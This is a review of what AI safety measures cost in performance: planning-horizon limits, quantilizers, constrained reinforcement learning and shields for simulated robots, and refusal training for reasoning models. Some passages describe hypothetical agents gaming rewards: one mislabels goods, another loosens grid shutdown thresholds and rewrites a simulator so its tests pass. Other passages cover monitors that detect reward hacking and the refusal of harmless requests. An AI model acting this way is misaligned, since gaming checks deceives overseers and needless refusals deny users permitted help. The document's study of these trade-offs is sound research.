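Silver and colleagues measured playing strength in a tournament with five seconds of thinking time per move. They calculated Elo ratings, which predict results from the difference between two players' ratings. A player with a 200-point lead is expected to win about 75% of games. AlphaGo Zero reached 5,185, while the same network without search, which played its most probable move, reached 3,055. Under the standard Elo formula, the weaker player's expected share of wins is 1/(1 + 10^(d/400)), where d is the rating gap. The table applies this formula to the network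 without search.

| Opponent | Opponent's rating | Gap | Expected wins for the network without search |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan (2015) | 3,144 | 89 | about 37 in 100 |
| AlphaGo Lee (2016) | 3,739 | 684 | about 2 in 100 |
| AlphaGo Master (2017) | 4,858 | 1,803 | about 1 in 32,000 |
| AlphaGo Zero with search | 5,185 | 2,130 | about 1 in 211,000 |

The last figure is an extrapolation, because checking it would take too many games. But the loss is clearly very large and, like the loss of Move 37, brings no safety benefit.

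AlphaGo Fan beat the European champion in 2015 using a search that ran on 176 graphics processors. Two years later, a network that looked no moves ahead was almost as strong, as the top row of the table shows.

### When a shorter horizon costs little or nothing

AlphaGo Zero's search uses the exact rules of Go, but most agents have to learn from experience how their world behaves, and errors in what they learn can accumulate over a long plan. In *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) showed that such an agent can do better by planning less far ahead than the task seems to require.

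The researchers set the planning horizon through the discount factor γ. A planner looks roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps ahead, so γ = 0.9 corresponds to 10 steps and γ = 0.99 to 100. They generated 1,000 small random worlds with ten states and two actions, and evaluated every policy at γ = 0.99. For each world, they recorded 5, 10, 20 or 50 sequences of ten random actions, estimated a model from them and calculated the model's best policy at various horizons. An intermediate horizon could produce a better policy than the full one, and the best horizon tended to lengthen as the data grew.

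The reason is overfitting, in which a planner fits chance patterns in its data. With γ = 0, the planner always takes the action with the highest immediate reward, so errors about what happens next don't affect its choice. With a long enough horizon, at least 256 of the 1,024 possible policies in these worlds could be optimal, depending on how actions lead from state to state. A planner with that many candidates and little data is likely to find one that looks good only by chance.

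Jiang and colleagues also prove an upper limit on the reward that a planner loses. It is the sum of two terms, where R is the largest possible reward per step and n is the number of times the data cover each action in each state:

- Loss from short-sightedness: R × (0.99 − γ) / (0.01 × (1 − γ))
- Loss from the faulty model: proportional to R / ((1 − γ)² × √n), and growing further with the number of policies that could be optimal

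Lengthening the horizon from 10 steps to 100 reduces the first term from 90R to zero but makes the second at least 100 times larger. Quadrupling the data halves the second term. A short horizon may therefore not hurt performance while an agent's model is poor, but hurt it substantially as the model improves. With an accurate model, only the loss from the short horizon remains. *On Structural Properties of MDPs That Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning* identifies features of a task's rewards and dynamics that keep this loss small.

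In 2020, Hamrick and colleagues studied MuZero, a successor to AlphaGo Zero that learns its own model of each game. They found that search was most useful during training, and that shallow search did as well as more elaborate methods except on the hardest reasoning tasks.

### Planning that the network has absorbed

AlphaGo Zero's network is strong without search because it was trained on the results of search. In each training position, the search usually finds better moves than the network proposes. Training then adjusts the network so that its move probabilities match the results of the search and its evaluation matches the eventual winner. The improved network makes the next round of searches stronger, and the cycle repeats. DeepMind trained its larger version on 29 million games in this way. By the end, the network could find many moves without search that it had once needed search to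 find.

In 2024, Ruoss and colleagues at DeepMind did something similar for chess. They used Stockfish, a powerful search-based program, to evaluate positions from 10 million games, and trained a network of 270 million parameters to predict those evaluations. Without searching, the network reached a rating of 2,895 in fast games against people on the website Lichess, which is grandmaster level. It remained weaker than Stockfish.

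So a cap on search may provide less safety than it seems to. Suppose a warehouse agent uses long searches during training and finds that it can raise its score by mislabelling damaged goods. If its network learns to imitate those searches, the agent may still mislabel goods after its developers switch the search off. The cap would still make it harder for the agent to find new ways to cheat in unfamiliar situations. But to prevent the mislabelling, the developers would have to limit planning during training too, or correct the reward.

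Capping search depth differs from capping the planning horizon. AlphaGo Zero's network estimates who will win the whole game, so a program that looked only one move ahead and chose the position with the best estimate would still be selecting moves based on a result that could be 200 moves away.

### Less thinking for reasoning models

Reasoning models are language models that write out intermediate steps before they answer. Developers can limit their run-time effort by shortening the reasoning or reducing the number of attempts, though these models don't usually run a tree search like AlphaGo Zero's. In December 2024, ARC Prize tested an early version of OpenAI's o3 on ARC-AGI, its set of abstract visual puzzles. The model solved 75.7% of the puzzles with 6 samples of reasoning per puzzle, and 87.5% with 1,024 samples, which took about 172 times as much computing.

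The lower-compute setting achieved 87% of the higher setting's score with less than 1% of the computing, but it failed on about twice as many puzzles (24.3% instead of 12.5%). Each doubling of the computing added about 1.6 percentage points on average. When answers are easy to check, as with puzzles, many users would choose the lower setting for its price alone, so a safety rule requiring it would not make them worse off.

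These scores are not evidence that less thinking makes a model safer, since it also leaves a monitor less reasoning to read. Shah and colleagues cite experiments in which monitors that could read a model's reasoning detected reward hacking significantly better than monitors that saw only its actions. They caution that the written reasoning may not reflect how the model reaches its answer. To the extent that it does, a strict limit on thinking removes evidence a monitor could use, as well as planning.

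### An agent that plans only N steps ahead

*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) proposes a stricter limit for hypothetical systems as capable as people. The agent learns a model of the world, and its designers then deliberately make the model wrong by having the modeled world end after N steps. The agent finds the best action in this shortened world, performs it in the real one and plans again from the new state. It can run for years, but at every step it plans as if nothing after the next N steps mattered.

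Holtman expects this to make human oversight easier, because the agent would never start a project that pays off only after N steps, and overseers would have fewer possible consequences to consider. Designers could also worry less about errors in the reward for events in the distant future. If people came into open conflict with the agent, they could exploit its short-sightedness.

Holtman doesn't measure how much performance is lost by limiting the planning horizon, but a simple example shows how the loss can occur. Suppose a machine costs 10 units and earns 1 unit a day. If the horizon N is 9 days, buying it appears to lose 1 unit, so the agent refuses. It repeats the same calculation every day and never buys the machine, giving up a profit of 355 units over a year. An agent with a horizon of 11 days would buy it immediately. To avoid such losses and still prevent harmful projects, N must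 be longer than worthwhile projects take to pay off and shorter than harmful ones take. No horizon long enough for useful work would prevent a theft that pays off the same afternoon.

### Choosing at random from the best actions

Satisficers and quantilizers limit how hard an agent optimises instead of how far ahead it looks. A satisficer accepts any action that is good enough. One objection is that it might build a second AI that maximises the score, since that could be an easy way to get a good enough result. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) developed the quantilizer partly to avoid this problem.

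A quantilizer starts from a base distribution D over actions, such as the probability that a person would take each one. It ranks the actions by measured reward, keeps the top fraction q and picks one of them at random, in proportion to its probability under D. With q = 1, it imitates people. As q approaches zero, it picks the highest-scoring action that a person might conceivably take.

Let Q(a) be the probability that the quantilizer picks action a, and let c(a) be the action's hidden harm, which is zero or more and does not appear in the measured reward.

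1. The top fraction has a total probability of q under D. To make the probabilities in this group add up to 1, the quantilizer divides each by q. All other actions get a probability of zero. Therefore Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q for every action.
2. The quantilizer's expected harm is the sum of Q(a) × c(a) over all actions.
3. Replacing Q(a) with D(a)/q can only increase this sum. The expected harm is therefore at most 1/q times the sum of D(a) × c(a), which is the expected harm of the base distribution.

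With q = 0.01, a quantilizer causes at most 100 times the expected harm of the people it imitates. A maximiser has no such limit. Suppose a trading strategy would do $1 billion of damage, and a human trader would choose it once in a trillion decisions. The strategy then adds a tenth of a cent per decision to the human trader's expected harm, and at most 10 cents to the quantilizer's. If it has the highest measured reward, a maximiser chooses it every time. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which summarises Taylor's work, quantilizing is also the optimal strategy among those that limit harm in this way.

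A similar limit applies to a language model that drafts n answers and outputs one of them. If an answer a has probability D(a) in a single draft, the model outputs it with probability at most n × D(a), because the answer has to appear among the drafts first. If o3's final answers on the puzzle test were always among its samples, the lower setting could make any particular answer at most 6 times as likely as it would be in a single sample, and the higher setting at most 1,024 times.

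Choosing q involves a trade-off. In the invented example below, the base distribution has an expected hidden harm of 0.1.

| q | Average measured reward | Greatest expected hidden harm (0.1 ÷ q) | Guaranteed true performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 0.1 | 49.9 |
| 0.1 | 70 | 1 | 69 |
| 0.01 | 80 | 10 | 70 |
| 0.001 | 85 | 100 | −15 |

The operators see only the measured reward, which improves every time they lower q. *Embedded Agency* (2019) criticises quantilizers because lowering q seems to improve performance until the system fails, possibly suddenly.

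The guarantee also depends on treating the choice as a single decision. If an agent makes three decisions in a row with q = 0.01, a particular sequence can be up to a million (100 × 100 × 100) times as likely as under the base distribution. Choosing one complete plan at the start restores the factor of 100, but the number of possible plans grows quickly with their length. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* gives a polynomial-time algorithm for tasks with many steps, so the computation need not be much harder than ordinary optimisation.

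MIRI argued in 2015 that a quantilizer would seldom hand its work to a maximiser if doing so was bizarre under the base distribution. In *Embedded Agency*, Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, also of MIRI, object that a quantilizer has no special reason to keep its restriction when it improves itself or builds other agents. The risk depends on whom the quantilizer imitates. Software engineers often build optimisers, so a base distribution drawn from their work would offer little protection.

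### Quantilizers in three simulated tasks

*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) tested quantilization on three tasks with deliberately flawed rewards. In the first, a car had to reach a finish line but earned reward for being far to the right. In the second, a one-legged robot had to hop forward but earned reward for leaning forward. The third was a pinball game in which the player could score indefinitely by trapping the ball between two bumpers, which Carey counted as cheating. The quantilizers learned from the highest-scoring human recordings, while ordinary RL agents maximised the flawed reward.

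All three RL agents found ways to cheat. The car stayed on the right-hand hill, the robot leaned forward and fell over, and the pinball agent trapped the ball. The quantilizers had better true performance than the RL agents in every task. With q = 0.01, the hopping robot also did much better than plain imitation of all the recordings, but larger values of q made little difference. In the other two tasks, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. A shortage of data may be part of the reason, since the top tenth of the pinball recordings is only 38 games.

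Carey also found that the guarantee depends on a limit to how much better an action can be than its measured reward suggests. Without that limit, hidden benefits and harms can cancel out on average across the base distribution, while the actions in the top fraction have only the harms. In that case, pure imitation has the better guarantee. Only pinball met the condition among the three tasks, but the quantilizers did best in the hopping task, where they had no guarantee.

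### Whether such limits cost too much

The inequality that protects against rare disasters also limits rare successes. If an expert would think of a brilliant move once in 10,000 attempts, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 plays it at most once in 100, even when it correctly ranks the move first. Such losses support what Shah and colleagues predicted in 2025, that satisficers and quantilizers would reduce performance too much. They acknowledge that researchers have not tested most methods for limiting optimisation in frontier systems, and they call for experiments to measure the trade-off.

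*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) offers a partial reply to DeepMind's verdict, though it doesn't address it directly. The paper considers an agent that maximises a fixed reward for outcomes, such as a coding agent that runs an electricity grid and earns reward for avoiding outages and passing simulated safety tests. A very capable agent might loosen the thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns and rewrite the simulator so that the tests still pass, whereas an agent that acted at random could hardly get a code change accepted. Under the model's assumptions, a sufficiently capable agent causes a catastrophe unless its designers supply an impractically large amount of information about what they want.

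Marklund and colleagues propose a soft limit as the remedy. The agent maximises λ × (expected measured reward) − (distance from a harmless baseline policy), where λ sets the strength of optimisation. At λ = 0 it follows the baseline, and at very high λ it behaves almost like an unrestricted maximiser. They prove that, however little information the designers supply, some measured reward and some positive λ give a better true result than the baseline. They call this "Goldilocks' Law". The theorem requires that some baseline policies are better than others, and it doesn't provide a way to find the right λ or predict the size of the improvement.

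The catastrophe result rests on the strong assumption that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of others. A second version allows perfect generalisation within groups of similar outcomes but none between groups. People and language models generalise much more flexibly than that, so designers may need less information than the theorem implies.

Marklund and colleagues agree with DeepMind that limiting an agent's capability also limits its value, and they would prefer a method that avoids the loss, perhaps by letting the agent keep learning people's preferences as it works. DeepMind compares the limits with better oversight or MONA, either of which might prevent reward hacking while losing less value, whereas Marklund and colleagues compare them with a powerful agent whose flawed reward nobody corrects. Almost any limit would lose less value than that agent would.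 Developers already use mild limits of this kind when they keep a language model close to its original version during RL or stop the training early.

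## Simulated robots with a limit on accidents

Designers can weaken an agent's optimisation in general with a short planning horizon or a quantilizer, hoping to remove harmful plans even though some good ones are lost too. When they can count the harm directly, they can instead limit the count and leave the agent's optimisation otherwise unrestricted. Researchers have tested this approach extensively on simulated robots, whose collisions are easy to count and hurt nobody.

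The standard description of such a task is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). In an ordinary Markov decision process, an agent takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state that depends only on the last state, the action and chance. A CMDP adds a second score, the cost, which measures harm. Each collision might cost 1, for example. Designers choose a limit d, and training looks for the policy that does best within it:

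maximise E[r₀ + r₁ + … + r_T] subject to E[c₀ + c₁ + … + c_T] ≤ d

Here rₜ is the reward at step t, cₜ is the cost, T is the last step, and E means the average over many episodes. An episode is one attempt at the task from start to finish.

### The price of a limit

Suppose a delivery robot has two routes. The fast one earns 10 per trip and has an average accident cost of 0.2, while the slow one earns 6 and has no accidents. If the robot takes the fast route on a share p of its trips, it earns 6 + 4p on average, and its average accident cost is 0.2p. If the limit d on that average cost is 0.05, the robot can take the fast route on at most a quarter of its trips, and it then earns 7 on average.

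| Limit d | Trips on the fast route | Average reward | Reward gained per unit of extra cost allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 6 | 20 |
| 0.05 | 25% | 7 | 20 |
| 0.1 | 50% | 8 | 20 |
| 0.2 | all | 10 | 0 |
| 0.3 | all | 10 | 0 |

The last column is the shadow price. At d = 0.05, tightening the limit by 0.01 reduces reward by 0.2, or 20 per unit. Above d = 0.2, the constraint doesn't bind, so the shadow price is zero.

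The usual way to train within such a limit is the Lagrangian method, which charges the agent a fine λ, called the multiplier, for each unit of cost. Training looks for the policy that maximises

reward − λ × (cost − d)

while adjusting λ, which cannot go below zero, in the direction that makes this expression smaller. In the example:

1. After the fine, the fast route is worth 10 − 0.2λ and the slow route 6.
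2. If λ is below 20, the robot always takes the fast route. Its cost of 0.2 exceeds the limit, so λ rises.
3. If λ is above 20, the robot always takes the slow route. Its cost of 0 is under the limit, so λ falls.
4. At λ = 20 the two routes are equally good, and the robot can mix them to meet the limit exactly.

The multiplier therefore ends up equal to the shadow price, because the agent would cause more accidents if the fine were lower than the reward from an extra unit of cost, and fewer if it were higher.

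OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) explains the advantage of constrained RL over an ordinary penalty with the example of a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. In ordinary RL, designers set the fine before training and find out afterwards how many collisions it leads to. In constrained RL, they choose an acceptable collision rate, and the fine is determined during training. The delivery robot shows why the right fine is hard to guess. The robot always takes the fast route with a fine of 19 and the slow route with a fine of 21, and no fixed fine reliably produces one fast trip in four.

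With more options, each further tightening of the limit usually loses more reward. Suppose we add a third route that earns 9 at a cost of 0.1. Lowering d from 0.2 to 0.1 then loses 1, while lowering it from 0.1 to 0 loses 3. An equal step down never loses less than the one before it, because an agent can mix two policies. If it flips a coin between the best policies for limits of 0.1 and 0.3, its average cost is at most 0.2 and its average reward is halfway between theirs. The best policy for 0.2 does at least that well, so lowering the limit from 0.3 to 0.2 loses no more than lowering it from 0.2 to 0.1. Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026), in *CRAX*, saw this pattern when they trained simulated robots with limits of 15, 25 and 35. Lowering the limit from 25 to 15 lost much more reward than raising it to 35 gained.

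The limit applies only to the average cost, so a robot that obeys d = 0.05 still takes the fast, dangerous route on a quarter of its trips. For this reason, Goodall (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models*, considers CMDP methods unsuitable where a single failure could be catastrophic. Designers can instead limit the probability of a very bad episode, or the average cost of the worst few percent of episodes. If the expected cost of every trip had to be at most 0.05, the robot would never take the fast route and would earn 6.

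### OpenAI's Safety Gym

Safety Gym is a set of simulated tasks that OpenAI released in 2019 for comparing constrained methods. Each task uses one of three robots: Point, which slides and turns on a flat surface; Car, which has two driven wheels; or Doggo, which has four legs. The robot must reach a series of goals, press the right buttons or push a box to a target. Dangerous zones, fragile vases, pillars and moving objects get in the way, and their layout changes in every episode. Each step with an unsafe contact adds 1 to a total that constrained methods try to keep under a limit. Eighteen tasks include these dangers, and half of those are harder versions with more obstacles.

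In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei set a limit of 25 steps of unsafe contact per 1,000-step episode, or 2.5% of the time. They compared two standard RL methods, PPO and TRPO, with Lagrangian versions of both and with Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), which recalculates the penalty from scratch at every training update. The table gives averages over all 18 tasks as a percentage of the result for unconstrained PPO.

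| Method | Reward | Cost above the limit, after training | Cost per step over all of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| TRPO | 109% | 113% | 100% |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 24% | 3% | 25% |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 33% | 2% | 27% |
| CPO | 78% | 59% | 65% |

The robots trained with Lagrangian methods almost met the accident limit but lost between two thirds and three quarters of the reward. CPO kept 78% of the reward but usually exceeded the limit, so that figure doesn't show how much reward a robot can earn while staying within it. Adding obstacles increased the loss. PPO-Lagrangian kept 35% of the reward at the easier level and 13% at the harder one.

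These losses have two sources, and the table doesn't show how much each contributes. Some reward is only available to a robot that takes dangerous shortcuts, so any safe robot must give it up. A safe robot could have earned the rest if the training method had found a better policy. The second source clearly matters for Doggo, which learned to walk and scored well without constraints but earned about 0% of that reward when trained with PPO-Lagrangian. A robot that makes no progress may easily stay within a collision limit, but a safe walking robot is surely possible. Ray and colleagues tuned the methods by hand, ran each only three times, and warned against treating the results as the best each method could do.

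### Whether the gap has narrowed

*Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) rebuilt the tasks with more robots and added races in which a robot earns reward for running but must obey a speed limit. In the races, PPO-Lagrangian committed 98% fewer speed-limit violations than PPO and earned 45% less reward. The constrained methods all earned similar rewards, which suggests that most of the lost reward had come from speeding, so better training could not recover it within the limit.

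Navigation results varied more. On the easier goal task with the Point robot, TRPO-Lagrangian stayed within the limit and earned 72% of PPO's reward, while PPO-Lagrangian earned 47% and still exceeded the limit by half. Ji and colleagues also found that Lagrangian methods swing between far too dangerous and far too cautious. This may be because a small change in the fine can change behavior sharply, as when the delivery robot switches routes at a fine of around 20. Adjusting the fine with a PID controller, which responds to the size of an error, how long it has lasted and how fast it is changing, reduced the swings.

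Tomilin and colleagues built the CRAX benchmark in 2026. It runs on graphics processors, so they could train each robot for 500 million steps and usually repeat the training ten times. The table gives the reward on some of the easier CRAX tasks, with the cost in brackets. The cost limit is again 25. FOCOPS is a constrained method that restricts how much the policy changes at each update.

| Task | PPO, no constraint | PPO-Lagrangian | FOCOPS |
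|---|---|---|---|
| Reach goals (Point) | 36.6 (100.4) | 34.3 (24.9) | 37.2 (25.1) |
| Push a box (Point) | 64.5 (227.7) | 26.6 (17.6) | 64.3 (24.4) |
| Run under a speed limit (humanoid) | 5,376 (1,153) | 2,443 (12.0) | 228 (3.1) |
| Walk under a low ceiling (humanoid) | 5,230 (20.2) | 2,793 (6.4) | 2,564 (6.4) |

In the goal task, PPO-Lagrangian kept 94% of unconstrained PPO's reward with a quarter of its cost. In the box task, one constrained method lost almost no reward and the other lost 59%, so the constraint can explain very little of the larger loss. Much of that loss came from a general training setting that limits how far one update can change the policy. When Tomilin and colleagues lowered this setting in shorter test runs, PPO-Lagrangian's reward rose from 25 to 81 and its cost stayed just under the limit. They didn't retune unconstrained PPO in the same way, so comparing its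 reward of 64.5 with the 81 would be unfair.

On the ceiling task, unconstrained PPO already stayed within the limit, so the shadow price is zero, meaning that loosening the limit would not raise the reward. The constrained robots still earned about half as much reward as the unconstrained ones, and that loss must come from the training methods or from chance differences between runs.

Constrained training sometimes produces more reward than unconstrained training. On a harder version of the goal task, FOCOPS reached a reward of 73.3 with a safety cost of 24.6, while unconstrained PPO reached 30.0 with a safety cost of 97.3. Unconstrained training allowed the same safe policy, but PPO didn't find it. Comparisons with unconstrained PPO therefore give only a rough measure of the reward lost to safety.

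For a simple robot among obstacles, the gap has narrowed a great deal since 2019 and has closed on some tasks. Part of the improvement comes from 50 times as much training as the Point robot received in 2019, and the tasks also changed. Training time matters in other recent work too. Neither method in *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) met the limit on a Point goal task after a million steps. When the limit restricts what earns reward, such as speed, robots still lose about half their reward. Camera images make both problems worse. On five of CRAX's eight tasks, no method learned anything useful from images, with or without a constraint.

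Researchers now apply constrained training to vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and spoken or written instructions into robot movements. *ShieldVLA* (2026) reports 57% less safety cost than an earlier constrained method, SafeVLA, and a task success rate 0.13 higher. It trains the model to pursue reward only in situations estimated to be safe, and to focus on recovery in the others. Better engineering has improved safety and task success together here, but without an unconstrained method in the comparison, we can't tell how much performance either constrained method gives up.

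### Accidents during training

A robot that is safe after training may have had many accidents during it. In the Safety Gym results, PPO-Lagrangian's final cost above the limit was 3% of PPO's, but its cost per step over all of training was 25% of PPO's. The second figure includes accidents that the limit allowed, so the two aren't directly comparable. Even a Point robot that obeyed the limit throughout its 10 million training steps could have made 250,000 unsafe contacts.

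In CRAX, a method called P3O learned faster on average than the Lagrangian methods but broke the limit most during training. Its humanoid runner finished with a cost of 19, below the limit of 25, but during training it exceeded the limit by more than 25 on average. The total cost can also hide how serious the accidents were. A robot that brushes against 100 obstacles can have the same total as one that spends 100 steps in a row inside a dangerous zone. *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (2024) therefore proposes measuring the longest run of unsafe steps.

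This matters mainly when the robot must learn in the real world rather than in a simulator. Ray and colleagues point out that standard methods without a memory of past experience have to keep having accidents to learn from them. One remedy is to have the robot learn from predicted accidents instead. *SafeDojo* (2026) trains a robot inside a learned video model that predicts what an action would look like and how likely it is to cause a collision. Another remedy is to avoid actions whose safety is uncertain. The method in *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) does this, and it met its safety constraint in every training episode on two Safety Gym tasks.

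### Blocking unsafe actions with a shield

A shield is a separate program that checks each action before the robot performs it. If the action isn't on the list of allowed actions for the current state, the shield substitutes one that is. A strict shield doesn't give the robot the small allowance of accidents that a constraint does. In the earlier example, a shield could block the fast route altogether, which would leave the robot with 6 instead of 7.

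Shields can still improve performance, because the robot wastes fewer attempts on actions that end in a crash. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) found that shielded agents did at least as well as unshielded ones in every scenario, and learned better in most. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a grid world with a pursuer, where the unshielded agent never learned to escape and its reward stayed low. The shield handled escaping for the other agent, which was then free to learn the task.

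The main expense is knowledge. Someone must know in advance, at least approximately, which actions are unsafe. Goodall's shield needs a simple, trusted backup controller and a region in which that controller can keep the robot safe indefinitely. It then works as follows:

1. The learned policy proposes an action.
2. The shield predicts where the action would lead, and whether the backup controller could bring the robot from there back to the safe region within N steps.
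3. If this is likely enough, the action goes ahead. Otherwise the backup controller takes over.

The designers set the acceptable probability of failure for each step, and the total risk is at most the sum over all steps. To keep the total at or below 1% over 1,000 steps, they could allow 1 in 100,000 per step. The proof holds for any learned policy, however complicated, because it relies only on the backup controller and an accurate estimate of the prediction errors. The shield may block good actions because their predicted outcomes are uncertain. Calculating the largest safe region quickly becomes impractical as the number of variables that describe the robot grows.

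Learning the shield from experience requires less prior knowledge but weakens the guarantee. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a simulated city where pedestrians fill the shortest route during school hours. The agent chooses among manoeuvres such as driving up to the next junction, and the shield learns the probability that each manoeuvre will end safely. The shield multiplies the agent's preference for each manoeuvre by that probability and rescales the results to add up to 1. If the agent prefers "up" to "left" by 80% to 20%, and these are safe with probabilities of 0.1 and 1, the new preferences are about 29% and 71%, so the agent is less likely to choose the dangerous manoeuvre but still can.

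On the larger of two maps, this shield led to 83% fewer violations during training than a Lagrangian version of the same agent, with a similar final reward. When the researchers trained the shield beforehand, violations fell almost to zero, though gathering the experience for that training can also involve accidents. They also assumed correct safety rules and perfect sensors. A shield that learns while it works needs to try actions outside the allowed set to find out whether they are safe, a further trade-off that *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) discusses.

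Designers can combine the two approaches by training with a constraint and adding a shield to the finished robot. *VLSA* (2025) argues for such a shield on vision-language-action models, because constrained training alone leaves their safety dependent on what a network outputs. *From bits to atoms* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robot safety, also recommends blocking unsafe commands at run time, and notes that a harmlessly worded instruction can still lead to a dangerous movement.

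### Harms that nobody wrote down

Constraints and shields protect only against the harms their designers describe. In Safety Gym's easier goal tasks, for example, a vase stands in the robot's way, but hitting it carries no penalty. A robot could knock it over in every episode and still count as perfectly safe. An unlisted harm has a shadow price of zero, so the robot will cause any amount of it for a little more reward. A strict limit can even increase unlisted harm if the easiest way around a listed danger leads through an unlisted one.

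Ray and colleagues acknowledge the criticism that constraints merely move the difficulty from writing a good reward to writing a good cost. They reply that methods for learning a reward from human judgements can also learn a cost, and they expect a learned cost to be more reusable. A reward for assembling one product is of little use for assembling another, but a cost for hitting people applies to both. This was a conjecture in 2019, and their experiments didn't test it. Ji and colleagues mention studies that used constrained training to make language models less toxic, a goal close to that of refusal training. ShieldVLA replaces hand-labelled costs with scores from a vision-language model that follows a written rubric. The model can recognise dangerous situations that no programmer anticipated, but somebody still has to write the rubric, and the model can misjudge what it sees.

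A second reply is to penalise side effects in general. In 2018, Victoria Krakovna and colleagues proposed a penalty called relative reachability. It measures the share of possible situations that the robot could have brought about if it had done nothing, but no longer can. For example, a room with 10 squares and one vase has 20 possible situations, 10 with the vase intact and 10 with it broken. Once the robot breaks the vase, it can never again reach the first 10, so the penalty is 10/20, or 0.5, even without a specific rule about vases.

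This penalty also falls on useful changes that cannot be undone, such as baking a cake or cutting wood to size. Ray and colleagues make the same objection to the stricter rule that every action must be reversible. The penalty misses some harms, because a robot can frighten someone or read a private letter without making any physical situation unreachable. Designers must also choose how heavily to weigh the penalty against the reward, which is the kind of guess that constraints were meant to avoid. In 2019 Rohin Shah and others suggested inferring some preferences from the state in which people leave a room. If a vase is still intact in a busy hallway, people have probably been walking around it.

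Designers can also forbid everything they haven't approved, for example by letting an office assistant open only the files on a list. Goodall's shield does this for movement. The robot starts in a region known to be safe and leaves only when the shield predicts with confidence that it can return. This rule covers unfamiliar positions and speeds, but "safe" still means staying within boundaries that someone defined. A list of approved actions guards against more unforeseen harms, but also blocks every useful action that nobody thought to approve.

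## Language models trained and filtered to refuse dangerous requests

Developers can train a language model further so that it refuses dangerous requests, such as a request for instructions for making nerve gas. They can also add a filter, a separate program that reads the conversation and stops dangerous text before it reaches the user. The extra training changes parameters that the model also uses for other tasks, so it can weaken unrelated skills such as mathematics. A filter does not affect those skills, but it uses computing power in every conversation. Both methods can block harmless requests, such as a parent's question about which household cleaners give off toxic fumes when mixed.

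In *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026), Canale reviews early measurements of the alignment tax. In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI found that training on human ratings made InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, worse at some public language tests. Mixing in updates from the original training text removed much of the loss. Bai and colleagues at Anthropic reported that year that such training lowered the scores of models with fewer than about 10 billion parameters but raised those of models with 13 and 52 billion. Their training aimed at helpfulness as well as harmlessness, so the gain is weak evidence about the effect of refusal training alone.

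### Reasoning models that refuse more and solve less

Reasoning models add a complication, because teaching a model to reason can undo its earlier safety training. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*, measured what it costs to restore that safety afterwards. They took three open reasoning models with 32 billion parameters, all built from the same Qwen model, and trained each one further on 1,000 safety examples, five times over. They compared two sets of examples:

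- **DirectRefusal** pairs each harmful question with a short, fixed thought and an immediate refusal.
- **SafeChain** has a long chain of reasoning before each answer.

The reasoning tests were AIME 2024 and MATH500, two sets of mathematics problems, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. To measure safety, the researchers asked 1,000 new harmful questions and used a moderation model to count the harmful answers. The table shows the results for their main model, s1.1-32B.

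| Version | Average reasoning accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| Reasoning model | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| Reasoning model + DirectRefusal | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| Reasoning model + SafeChain | 56.3% | 30.8% |

DirectRefusal almost eliminated harmful answers but lowered accuracy by 31 points, leaving the model less accurate on these tests than Qwen was before it was trained to reason. SafeChain lowered accuracy by 7 points, but the model still answered almost a third of the harmful questions.

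The other two models also lost about 15 points on GPQA after DirectRefusal. After SafeChain, DeepSeek's model lost 1 point, and its harmful answers fell from 50.7% to 42.1%. The other, LIMO, lost 8 points, and its harmful answers rose slightly, from 29.5% to 30.5%. Huang and colleagues suggest that DeepSeek's model lost so little because the SafeChain examples, written by another DeepSeek model, resembled its own reasoning.

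GPQA scores in this study are based on 198 questions, so DeepSeek's 1-point loss amounts to two questions and could easily be chance. The 31-point loss is far too large to be explained by chance. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites a review of 445 benchmark articles, only 16% of which used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

The large loss may still reflect a crude method. The DirectRefusal training took ten minutes on eight graphics processors and used only examples with the same short thought followed by a refusal. It may have taught the model to stop thinking early, whatever the question. The main results do not include a model given the same amount of extra training on harmless material, so they do not show how much of the loss came from safety training in particular.

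The safety score also has a weakness, because a model that refused every request would score a perfect 0%, and the researchers did not count refusals of harmless requests. One of their "harmful" questions asks for the Spanish equivalent of an English swear word, a question many people would expect a language model to answer.

### Removing the damaging part of an update

Training reduces a model's loss, a number that measures its errors on a set of examples. The gradient of the loss describes how quickly the loss rises as each parameter increases, so a training step moves the parameters slightly in the opposite direction. A step that reduces the loss on safety examples may increase the loss on mathematics. Developers can counteract this by mixing general examples into the safety training, which requires more computing, or by penalising the model for drifting from its earlier version, which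 also slows the safety training.

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, instead remove the part of each safety step that would affect general abilities. Their method, Orthogonal Gradient Projection for Safety Alignment (OGPSA), works as follows:

1. Choose a few small sets of general examples, for instance on reasoning, coding and truthfulness, and calculate the gradient of the loss on each.
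2. Turn these gradients into a set of perpendicular directions of length 1, dropping any that nearly repeat the others.
3. Calculate the safety gradient, g.
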